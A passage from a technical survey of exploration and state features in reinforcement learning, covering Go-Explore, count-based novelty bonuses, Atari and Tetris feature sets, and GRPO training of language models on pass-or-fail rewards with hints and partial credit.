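Go-Explore also keeps an archive, but of places to which the agent can return. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys, doors and treasure that can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. They argue that exploration bonuses fail there for two reasons:

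- **Detachment:** An agent may explore half of one area, wander into another and never go back, because it has already used up the bonus on the path to the unexplored half.
- **Derailment:** The random actions that help an agent explore also make it miss long, precise routes. If 1% of actions are random and any random action ruins the attempt, a route of 300 actions succeeds only 5% of the time.

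Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and starts with only the initial state in its archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Restore the game to the saved state for that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. Save each new cell with the route to it. For a known cell, replace the old route if the new one scores higher, or if it is shorter and scores the same.

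This search uses no neural network. Afterwards, Ecoffet and colleagues train a network to play from the screen, with randomness added to the game. Training begins near the end of a successful route, and the starting point moves earlier in the route as the network improves. The network never receives the cells as input, so the choice of cells affects only which routes the search finds.

One definition of a cell needed no knowledge of the game and shrank each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image with few brightness levels. The other used hand-chosen features: the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the rooms where the character had found its current keys.

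| | Shrunken images | Hand-chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rooms found | 35 | 238 |
| Exploration runs that finished level 1 | 57% | 100% |
| Game frames needed to finish level 1 | 640 million | 57.6 million |
| Average score of the trained networks | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The frame counts understate the advantage of the hand-chosen features because the 640 million figure excludes runs that never finished the level. The final scores overstate the advantage because all levels after the third are nearly identical, so a network that had learned from routes through three levels could continue through about 50 on average.

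The hand-chosen features defined the cells, and the program also used one of them, the level number, to prefer cells in the highest level reached so far. This reduced the time it spent on a bug that makes gems appear endlessly in the treasure room at the end of a level. With shrunken images, the highest-scoring route exploited that bug in 51 of the 57 runs that finished level 1, and Ecoffet and colleagues excluded such routes before training the network.

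In a later version, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, let the program adjust the size and brightness levels of the shrunken images as it explored. It tests each setting on recent frames and gives it the score

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread across the cells. H is 1 if the spread is even. If there are two cells and one holds 99% of the frames, H is 0.08. Producing five times the target number of cells divides the score by about 2.2. The formula therefore penalises both merging too many frames and merging too few.

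With these adjustable images, the trained networks beat the average human score on all eleven games tested. The team had chosen these games because they were hard to explore or because earlier algorithms scored below humans on them. Agent57, a separate system from about the same time, also passed human performance on every Atari game, though under easier test conditions. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the average score was 43,791 with adjustable images and 1,731,645 with hand-chosen features.

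Part of that score depended on restoring saved states. When the program instead had to learn a policy for returning to each cell, it scored 97,728 with the hand-chosen features, still more than eight times the previous best of 11,618.

A robot experiment in the same paper shows that good features are not always enough. A simulated arm had to place an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for succeeding. The cells recorded the position of the gripper, whether it was touching or holding the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and 99% of its 200 runs led to reliable policies. PPO with a count-based bonus on the same cells found no reward in 2 billion frames. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore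 could restore saved states and the PPO agent could not, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from that ability.

### Counting features

In Go-Explore, a state belongs either to a known cell or to a new one. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, measure familiarity by degrees, based on how common each of the state's features has been. If a feature has had its current value in N of the t steps so far, the estimated probability of that value is

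(N + ½)/(t + 1)

Multiplying these probabilities for all features gives the density of the state, ρ. The program also calculates ρ′, the density after one more visit to the same state. The generalised visit count, or pseudocount, is then

ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

and the exploration bonus is β divided by its square root, where β is a constant.

In the paper's example, the agent has been in a state with features (0, 1, 0) for three steps. The table gives the results for this state and for two the agent has never visited.

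| Features | Density | Pseudocount | Bonus with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The familiar state's pseudocount is close to its true count of three. The new state that shares two features with the familiar state gets a smaller bonus than the other new state.

Martin and colleagues tested the bonus on five Atari games. The agents with and without the bonus both learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, and used the same input features. The agent without the bonus explored by occasionally taking random actions.

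| Game | Random actions | Feature-count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 2,745 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,169 |
| Frostbite | 1,394 | 2,770 |
| Q*bert | 3,895 | 4,112 |
| Freeway | 29.9 | 0 |

The bonus helped most in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, which have sparse rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent visited up to 14 rooms with the bonus but rarely left the first room without it. These two games had five runs each, and the others had only two. Because the inputs were the same, exploration accounts for the gains.

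### Wrong measures of novelty

A novelty measure can group together states that require different actions. The Atari game Pitfall has only 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions bring small penalties. Ordinary agents learn to avoid the penalties by standing still or moving back and forth near the start, and they score about zero. Go-Explore with its original shrunken images explored 22 rooms but found no reward. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure to states that look almost identical but require different actions, which the program stored as a single cell. With twice as many brightness levels, it explored up to 30 rooms but then ran out of memory.

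With the room number and position as features, Go-Explore visited all 255 rooms and found routes worth 70,264 points on average. But training a network on the full routes failed. The network saw only the screen, so it could not use the room number to tell similar rooms apart. Its recurrent layer could in principle remember earlier rooms, but training often started mid-route, without that history. Training on shorter routes succeeded, and the resulting networks averaged 59,494 points. The later version found routes to rewards using adjustable images instead of the room number, and networks trained on those routes averaged 6,954 points.

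Counting features separately can also hide important differences. Suppose an agent has spent 50 steps holding a key away from a door and 50 steps at the door without the key. If "has the key" and "at the door" are the only features, the formula of Martin and colleagues gives a pseudocount of about 38 to standing at the door with the key, which has never happened. The agent would then get only a small bonus for the one combination that lets it through the door. Adding a third feature that is 1 only when the agent is at the door with the key would make that combination count as new.

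The opposite mistake is to count irrelevant differences as new. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the cars keep forming new patterns. The agent with the feature-count bonus learned to stand still and collect bonuses for new traffic patterns, so it scored nothing. Reducing the bonus coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.035 made it perform better than the agent without the bonus. A designer can therefore sometimes fix this problem by making the bonus smaller, without changing the features.

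Random measurement errors can also make a familiar outcome look new. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) uses novelty search to find materials and molecules with unusual combinations of properties. To reduce this problem, it fits a statistical model to all the results and compares new candidates with the model's smoothed estimates instead of the raw measurements. People still choose the features by deciding which properties matter, such as solubility or stability. They can add others, such as cost, if two substances with similar properties should count as different.

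### Feature combinations in Atari

Hand-made features can also serve as the agent's inputs. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, provide the clearest test of feature combinations, because they improved one feature set in stages and kept the learning algorithm the same. Their agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of yes-or-no features and learned with Sarsa(λ). The comparison includes two older sets, Basic and BASS, and three new ones:

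- **Basic** divides the screen into 224 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, giving 28,672 features.
- **BASS** adds pairs of Basic features at fixed positions, such as red in one particular tile and yellow in another.
- **B-PROS** adds pairs by relative position to the Basic features, such as yellow three tiles below red anywhere on the screen. It has about 6.9 million features.
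- **B-PROST** also compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which captures movement. It has about 20.6 million features.
- **Blob-PROST** replaces coloured pixels with connected patches of one colour, which often correspond to objects. It has about 115 million possible features, but most never occur.

The first comparison gave each agent 5,000 episodes of training.

| Game | Basic | BASS | B-PROS |
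|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.2 | −19.0 | 4.9 |
| Asterix | 862 | 860 | 4,079 |
| Breakout | 3.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Freeway | 11.3 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Q*bert | 614 | 497 | 1,100 |
| Space Invaders | 204 | 250 | 385 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding pairs of colours at fixed positions made little difference in most of these games, but adding pairs by relative position helped greatly in all except Montezuma's Revenge. Yet a relative pair contains less information than the fixed pairs, because it records how far apart two colours are but not where they are. Relative pairs probably helped because one weight covers the whole screen, so what the agent learns about a ball near its paddle in one place applies everywhere. The shared weight in the corridor sped up learning in the same way.

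The results for Basic and BASS come from earlier work, and Liang and colleagues tuned their own agent's settings on the first six of these games and three others. The gain extended beyond those games, and B-PROS had a higher average score than all four older feature sets in 41 of 53 games.

For the next comparison, they trained each agent for 200 million frames, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

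| Game | B-PROS | B-PROST | Blob-PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 300 | 346 | 778 |

Each score is an average over 24 runs. Adding movement features raised the average in 40 of 49 games. Blob-PROST had the highest average in 29 of the 49, and its lead over B-PROST was statistically significant in 23. Blob-PROST did badly in Asterix, perhaps because it joined separate objects into one patch.

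Liang and colleagues also compared Blob-PROST with the published results of DQN, which learns its own features from the screen. Blob-PROST's median run scored higher than DQN in 21 of 49 games. The comparison is inexact because DQN's published scores came from one run per game, at the point in training where it did best. Still, the result suggests that much of DQN's advantage over earlier linear agents came from the general kind of features its network could represent.

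In Montezuma's Revenge, better inputs helped much less than better exploration. The three feature sets raised the average score from 300 to 778, and scores with the best set varied by about as much as their average. Martin and colleagues used the same Blob-PROST features, and their exploration bonus raised the score from 400 to 2,745 with half as many training frames. Go-Explore passed 43,000 without hand-chosen features. The setups differ too much for exact comparisons, but the main obstacle was finding the rewards. In Pong, rewards are easy to find because every rally ends with a point for one side, and changing the inputs was enough to turn a losing agent into a winning one.

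### Tetris

Most Tetris programs consider every possible placement of the current piece, calculate features of the resulting board, and choose the placement whose features have the highest weighted sum. In a review of such programs, Thiery and Scherrer name feature design and the choice of weights as key components. The score is usually the number of lines cleared before the game ends. Even a mediocre player clears lines regularly, so the reward is not very sparse, and Tetris results provide little evidence about escaping decoys.

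Several teams used the same Tetris features, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis published in 1996. They are the height of each column, the difference in height between neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes.

| Method of choosing the weights | Average lines cleared |
|---|---|
| Linear programming (Farias and Van Roy, 2006) | about 4,500 |
| Policy gradient (Kakade, 2002) | 6,800 |
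| Cross-entropy method (Szita and Lőrincz, 2006) | 350,000 |

The first two figures come from *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019). The cross-entropy method draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each and keeps the best sets. It then draws new sets close to those and repeats. Added noise stops the range of weights from narrowing too early. With the same features, this method cleared about 50 times as many lines as Kakade's policy gradient, so the features had not limited the earlier programs.

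Thiery and Scherrer, in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, then compared several feature sets using the cross-entropy method. One set came from a player Dellacherie designed by hand. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, the best artificial player was handcrafted until 2008. Thiery and Scherrer's best program used nine features, including Dellacherie's, and cleared about 35 million lines per game, 100 times as many as Szita and Lőrincz's. The features may not account for all of this gain, because Thiery and Scherrer also changed how the method used noise.

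Tetris scores require care for two further reasons. The 35 million lines were cleared in a simplified version of the game that most researchers use, and the average in the original game was about 910,000, roughly 38 times lower. A small difference in play can also produce a large difference in score, because a game continues until the program loses. If the chance of losing is one in a million for each line cleared, the average score is about a million lines. Halving that chance doubles the average, even though the program may play almost every piece the same way.

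Most of the weakest results came from programs that estimated how many more lines they would clear from each board. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013) suggest that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions. As with order preservation, a program can choose the best placement if its scores rank that placement first, even if the scores are poor predictions.

Gabillon and colleagues tested this idea with a method that improves the policy directly, without a value function. A NIPS reviewer described its performance as essentially equal to the cross-entropy method's, and was convinced by the evidence that the standard features are unsuitable for estimating values. Earlier value-based methods also did poorly in SZ-Tetris, a restricted version of the game. *High-Dimensional Function Approximation for Knowledge-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Jaśkowski, Szubert and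 colleagues, 2015) reports that the best earlier learning results there came from direct policy search with handcrafted features. When a value-based agent does badly, a designer can therefore try direct policy search with the same features before designing new ones.

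## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, so the reward is as sparse as the one at the end of the corridor. The models trained in the experiments below are open and have one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

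### Scoring a group of answers

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem instead of training a critic. The program samples G answers, the checker gives them rewards R₁ to R_G, and each answer gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

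If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. The table gives the share of all-fail groups for other cases.

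| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 32 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

According to *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stalls when the group size times the success rate is far below 1 on most problems. In the paper's runs on 64,000 problems with groups of eight, many hard problems went a long time without a correct answer.

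This is data starvation. The exact gradient is small but not zero, and the estimated gradient is usually zero because none of the sampled answers passes. Larger groups of samples help, but they take proportionally more compute.

Training on the other problems in a batch also changes the model's weights, which can make hard problems even harder to learn. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected 256 problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training on these alone, the model solved 13.6% of them on one attempt. With about 1,000 easier problems mixed in, it solved only 2.2% of the hard ones. They attribute this to ray interference, the conflict between situations that Schaul and colleagues described. Entropy bonuses did not help, and made the model's choice of tokens increasingly random.

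Easier problems can also help a model learn harder ones. In a controlled task where the model never earned a reward, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that mixing in easier examples worked, while several specialised methods stayed at zero success. Whether easier problems help or interfere may depend partly on how closely they are related to the harder ones. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning of the hard one much more than a related one did.

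### Getting more from rare successes

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) measured how often groups had no signal in a task small enough to repeat many times. A small network earns a reward only if all eight binary tokens it produces are correct, so an untrained network succeeds once in 256 attempts on average. With 32 answers per group, roughly 90% of groups contained no correct answer at the start.

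Leaving out these groups, which have zero advantage, raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7%, averaged over 30 runs. According to Kaddour, the all-fail groups kept training stable through GRPO's penalty for moving away from the policy that had produced the answers. GRPO made several passes over each batch, and after the informative groups had changed the policy, the penalty on the all-fail groups pulled it back a little.

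Kaddour's own method, TPO, first decides how probable each answer in the group should become and then trains the model to match. The target for answer i is proportional to

(its old probability) × exp(uᵢ)

where uᵢ is the standardised reward. Suppose eight answers start out equally likely and one is correct. The correct answer's target share of the group is 75%, up from 12.5%. In an all-fail group, every uᵢ is zero and the target equals the old policy, so TPO cannot create a signal either. Its advantage is that it learns more from the few groups with a success, and it reached an error of 0.05% in the same task. The size of its lead depends on the settings, because GRPO's error ranged from 37.6% with two passes over each batch to 1.1% with sixteen.

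When a 1.7-billion-parameter language model was trained on a graph-colouring task, GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO reached a training score of about 0.96. On easier school mathematics, both methods ended at around 85% to 87%.

### A mediocre answer that is already likely

A pass-or-fail reward has no intermediate level to draw the model away from correct answers. Many training programs also reward partly right answers, or use a second model to score answers on a scale. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient can then get stuck on a mediocre answer for a long time.

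Their theorem concerns a single question with a finite list of possible answers, exact gradients and a separate score for each answer. The score of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its probability, r(y) its reward and V the current average reward. A fairly good answer that the model often gives can therefore gain faster than the best answer, if the best answer is rare. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer can then become less likely even while its own score rises.

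An error in the reward can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove this for a case where one answer is the best, one is mediocre but better than the initial average reward, and all the others are worse than that average. Training on false rewards that give the mediocre answer the lowest reward, but are otherwise correct, can reach nearly the best true reward sooner than training on the true rewards. The time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

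For example, in one of their experiments, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, the mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5, and three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a starting probability of 0.15. Solving the equations gives these figures.

| | True rewards | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial average reward | 0 | −0.9 |
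| Initial rate of the best answer's score | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Initial rate of the mediocre answer's score | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Lowest probability of the best answer | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Time until the best answer's probability is 0.9 | about 33,000 | about 15 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's score at first rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The policy eventually escapes, so this is a plateau. It has the same cause as the exponential slowdown that Li and colleagues proved for chains of decoys.

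The theorem covers only more extreme cases than this example. For these rewards, it requires the best answer to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers to start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. Its guarantee is also weak. If q is the best answer's starting probability, the training time is at least a constant times q^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most a constant times 1/q with the false ones. The ratio of these bounds doubles only when q becomes 8,192 times smaller. The example shows that the actual delay can be much longer than the theorem guarantees.

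When answers share features, the result changes because each answer's score also moves with the scores of similar answers. Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a feature vector of length 1.5 and varied its dot product with the mediocre answer's vector. At a dot product of 1.06, the best answer's score initially rises at a rate of 0.54 and the mediocre one's at 0.45, so learning the mediocre answer helps the policy find the best one. At −1.06, the best answer's score falls from the start. They adapt a result of Lin and colleagues to prove that, for some starting points with a negative dot product, the policy never earns more than the mediocre reward. Scoring the mediocre answer low helped the policy reach the best answer in the table, but if the two answers are similar enough, it can keep the policy from ever reaching it.

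### Partial credit for language models

To test this on language models, Shang and colleagues added two formatting rules to each of 4,000 prompts. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both.

In one pair of rules, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The model learned only the first rule, which is much easier, when it got partial credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both rules in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it produced enough fully correct answers early. When the two rules were about equally hard, the model usually learned both with either reward. Two other model families gave similar results. But in some other pairs with one much easier rule, the model learned both rules quickly with partial credit,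 and in one of these pairs it failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

Partial credit can also provide a training signal when there would otherwise be none. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs for a family of tasks it had never solved. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed produced the first full successes, but progress soon stalled with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. Switching back to the all-or-nothing reward then raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

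Shang and colleagues also tested 13 learned reward models, which score answers according to human preferences. Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the better answer first. Shang's team ignored errors where the wrongly favoured answer still scored below the language model's average, because training should rarely make such an answer more likely. This adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. One reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet a judge preferred the language model trained on it to the untrained one in under 1% of comparisons.

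### Hints during training

Designers of language models do not usually compute state features by hand, because the network learns its own, but they do choose the context, the text that the model reads before answering. Several groups have put hints there for problems the model cannot solve. *GHPO* (2025) describes a hard problem on which ordinary GRPO kept failing, but adding a hint produced at least one correct answer. A harder test is whether the model does better after the hint is removed.

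Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint and told it to continue. For each hard problem, they chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success, or a random short one if none did. Half of the training prompts on hard problems included the hint. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without hints. HMMT, a mathematics competition, was not part of the training set.

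| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

The gain remains when the model is tested without the hint, and it is largest where easy problems would otherwise have dominated training. The model was trained on the hard problems, so the HMMT column is better evidence of general improvement. On AIME, another competition, hints made almost no difference in the runs with 1,000 easy problems (62.0% against 61.9%). Training the model to imitate the full human solutions worked much worse than using their openings as hints, and left it solving 2.0% of the hard problems.

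Whether the gain carries over to problems without hints depends on how the model uses the hint. With the normal instruction, the model often went back over the steps it had been given. When Qu and colleagues told it to continue without repeating or mentioning those steps, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. They suggest that going back over the hint takes the model through reasoning it could also reach on its own.

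Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, found that hints can also hinder a model's learning. In their method, the model reads the reference solution to a problem it has failed, writes hints for itself and tries again. Hinted attempts keep producing both successes and failures, so they can dominate the updates. Their gradients were often nearly perpendicular to those from unhinted attempts. The table shows an eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy without hints on nine mathematics tests.

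| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| GRPO without hints | 47.6% |
| Hints with a fixed weight | 45.0% |
| Hints with a weight that fades as the model improves | 53.8% |

Before scaling, the fading weight is the fifth power of the share of all-fail groups among all-fail and mixed groups, so it falls from 0.33 when the share is 80% to 0.03 when it is 50%. The method also samples up to 32 extra answers for every failed problem, and Wang and colleagues do not compare it with plain GRPO using the same amount of compute.

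### Where the likeness to state features ends

A hint is like a state feature in that the designer adds an input and leaves the reward unchanged. It can also make learning easier without adding anything the agent strictly needs, as the noisy channel did in Allchin's hidden-automaton tests. But a state feature normally stays available after training, while the model has to do the task without the hint.

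A hint also differs from a feature that removes aliasing, such as the key in the corridor. The hint is a partial solution that moves the model closer to the reward, much like starting an episode halfway along the corridor. These mathematics problems usually have no aliasing to remove, because the model already sees the whole question and everything it has written. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. Without a hint, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and less than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the hint supplies the first five steps, it succeeds once in 32 attempts, and 22% of groups contain a success. Qu and colleagues likewise compare hints to methods that restart from useful states, including Go-Explore.

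A language model's internal representation is the closer counterpart of state features. It determines how learning one answer affects the probability of others. The results on feature similarity apply to it in principle, but they assume fixed features, as the ordering theorems do. Designers also have little direct control over the representation.

### New solutions or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether pass-or-fail training teaches a model new solutions or mainly makes it more likely to give solutions it could already find. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that training often raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes lowers.

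Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving some problems over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to about 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second.

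The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks the original model never solved, such as the programs in *RL Grokking Recipe* and the hard problems of Qu and colleagues. But a model can fail every recorded attempt at a problem it is able to solve. With a 2.3% chance of success per attempt, it fails 128 times in a row about one time in 20. When Qu and colleagues retested the original model, it solved 7.4% of their hard problems within 16 attempts. The rise in success to nearly 100% in *RL Grokking Recipe* is harder to explain as the model using existing solutions more often, although the rise began only with partial credit.

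Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the changes that produce the gain. They used 120 AIME problems to test a four-billion-parameter model and a copy of it trained with GRPO. They then let the original model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained copy's wherever the two models' first choices differed, which affected about 4% of tokens.

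| Who writes the answer | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own first choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Original model, using the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The original model can evidently carry out most of the reasoning once another model makes a few decisions for it. Simple sharpening does not reproduce those decisions. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the original model in a way that strongly favoured answers to which it already assigned high probability, and scores on AIME did not consistently improve. On an easier test, this sampling added about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 from training.

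The results also show that training made some solutions harder to reach. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. With 16 attempts, the trained model still solved more than the original, 40% compared with 30%.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of training. With only a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a problem until it happens to solve it, so training mostly strengthens solutions that the model already finds occasionally. Partial credit and hints let the model learn from problems it would otherwise always fail, and the clearest gains on such problems come from runs that used these methods.
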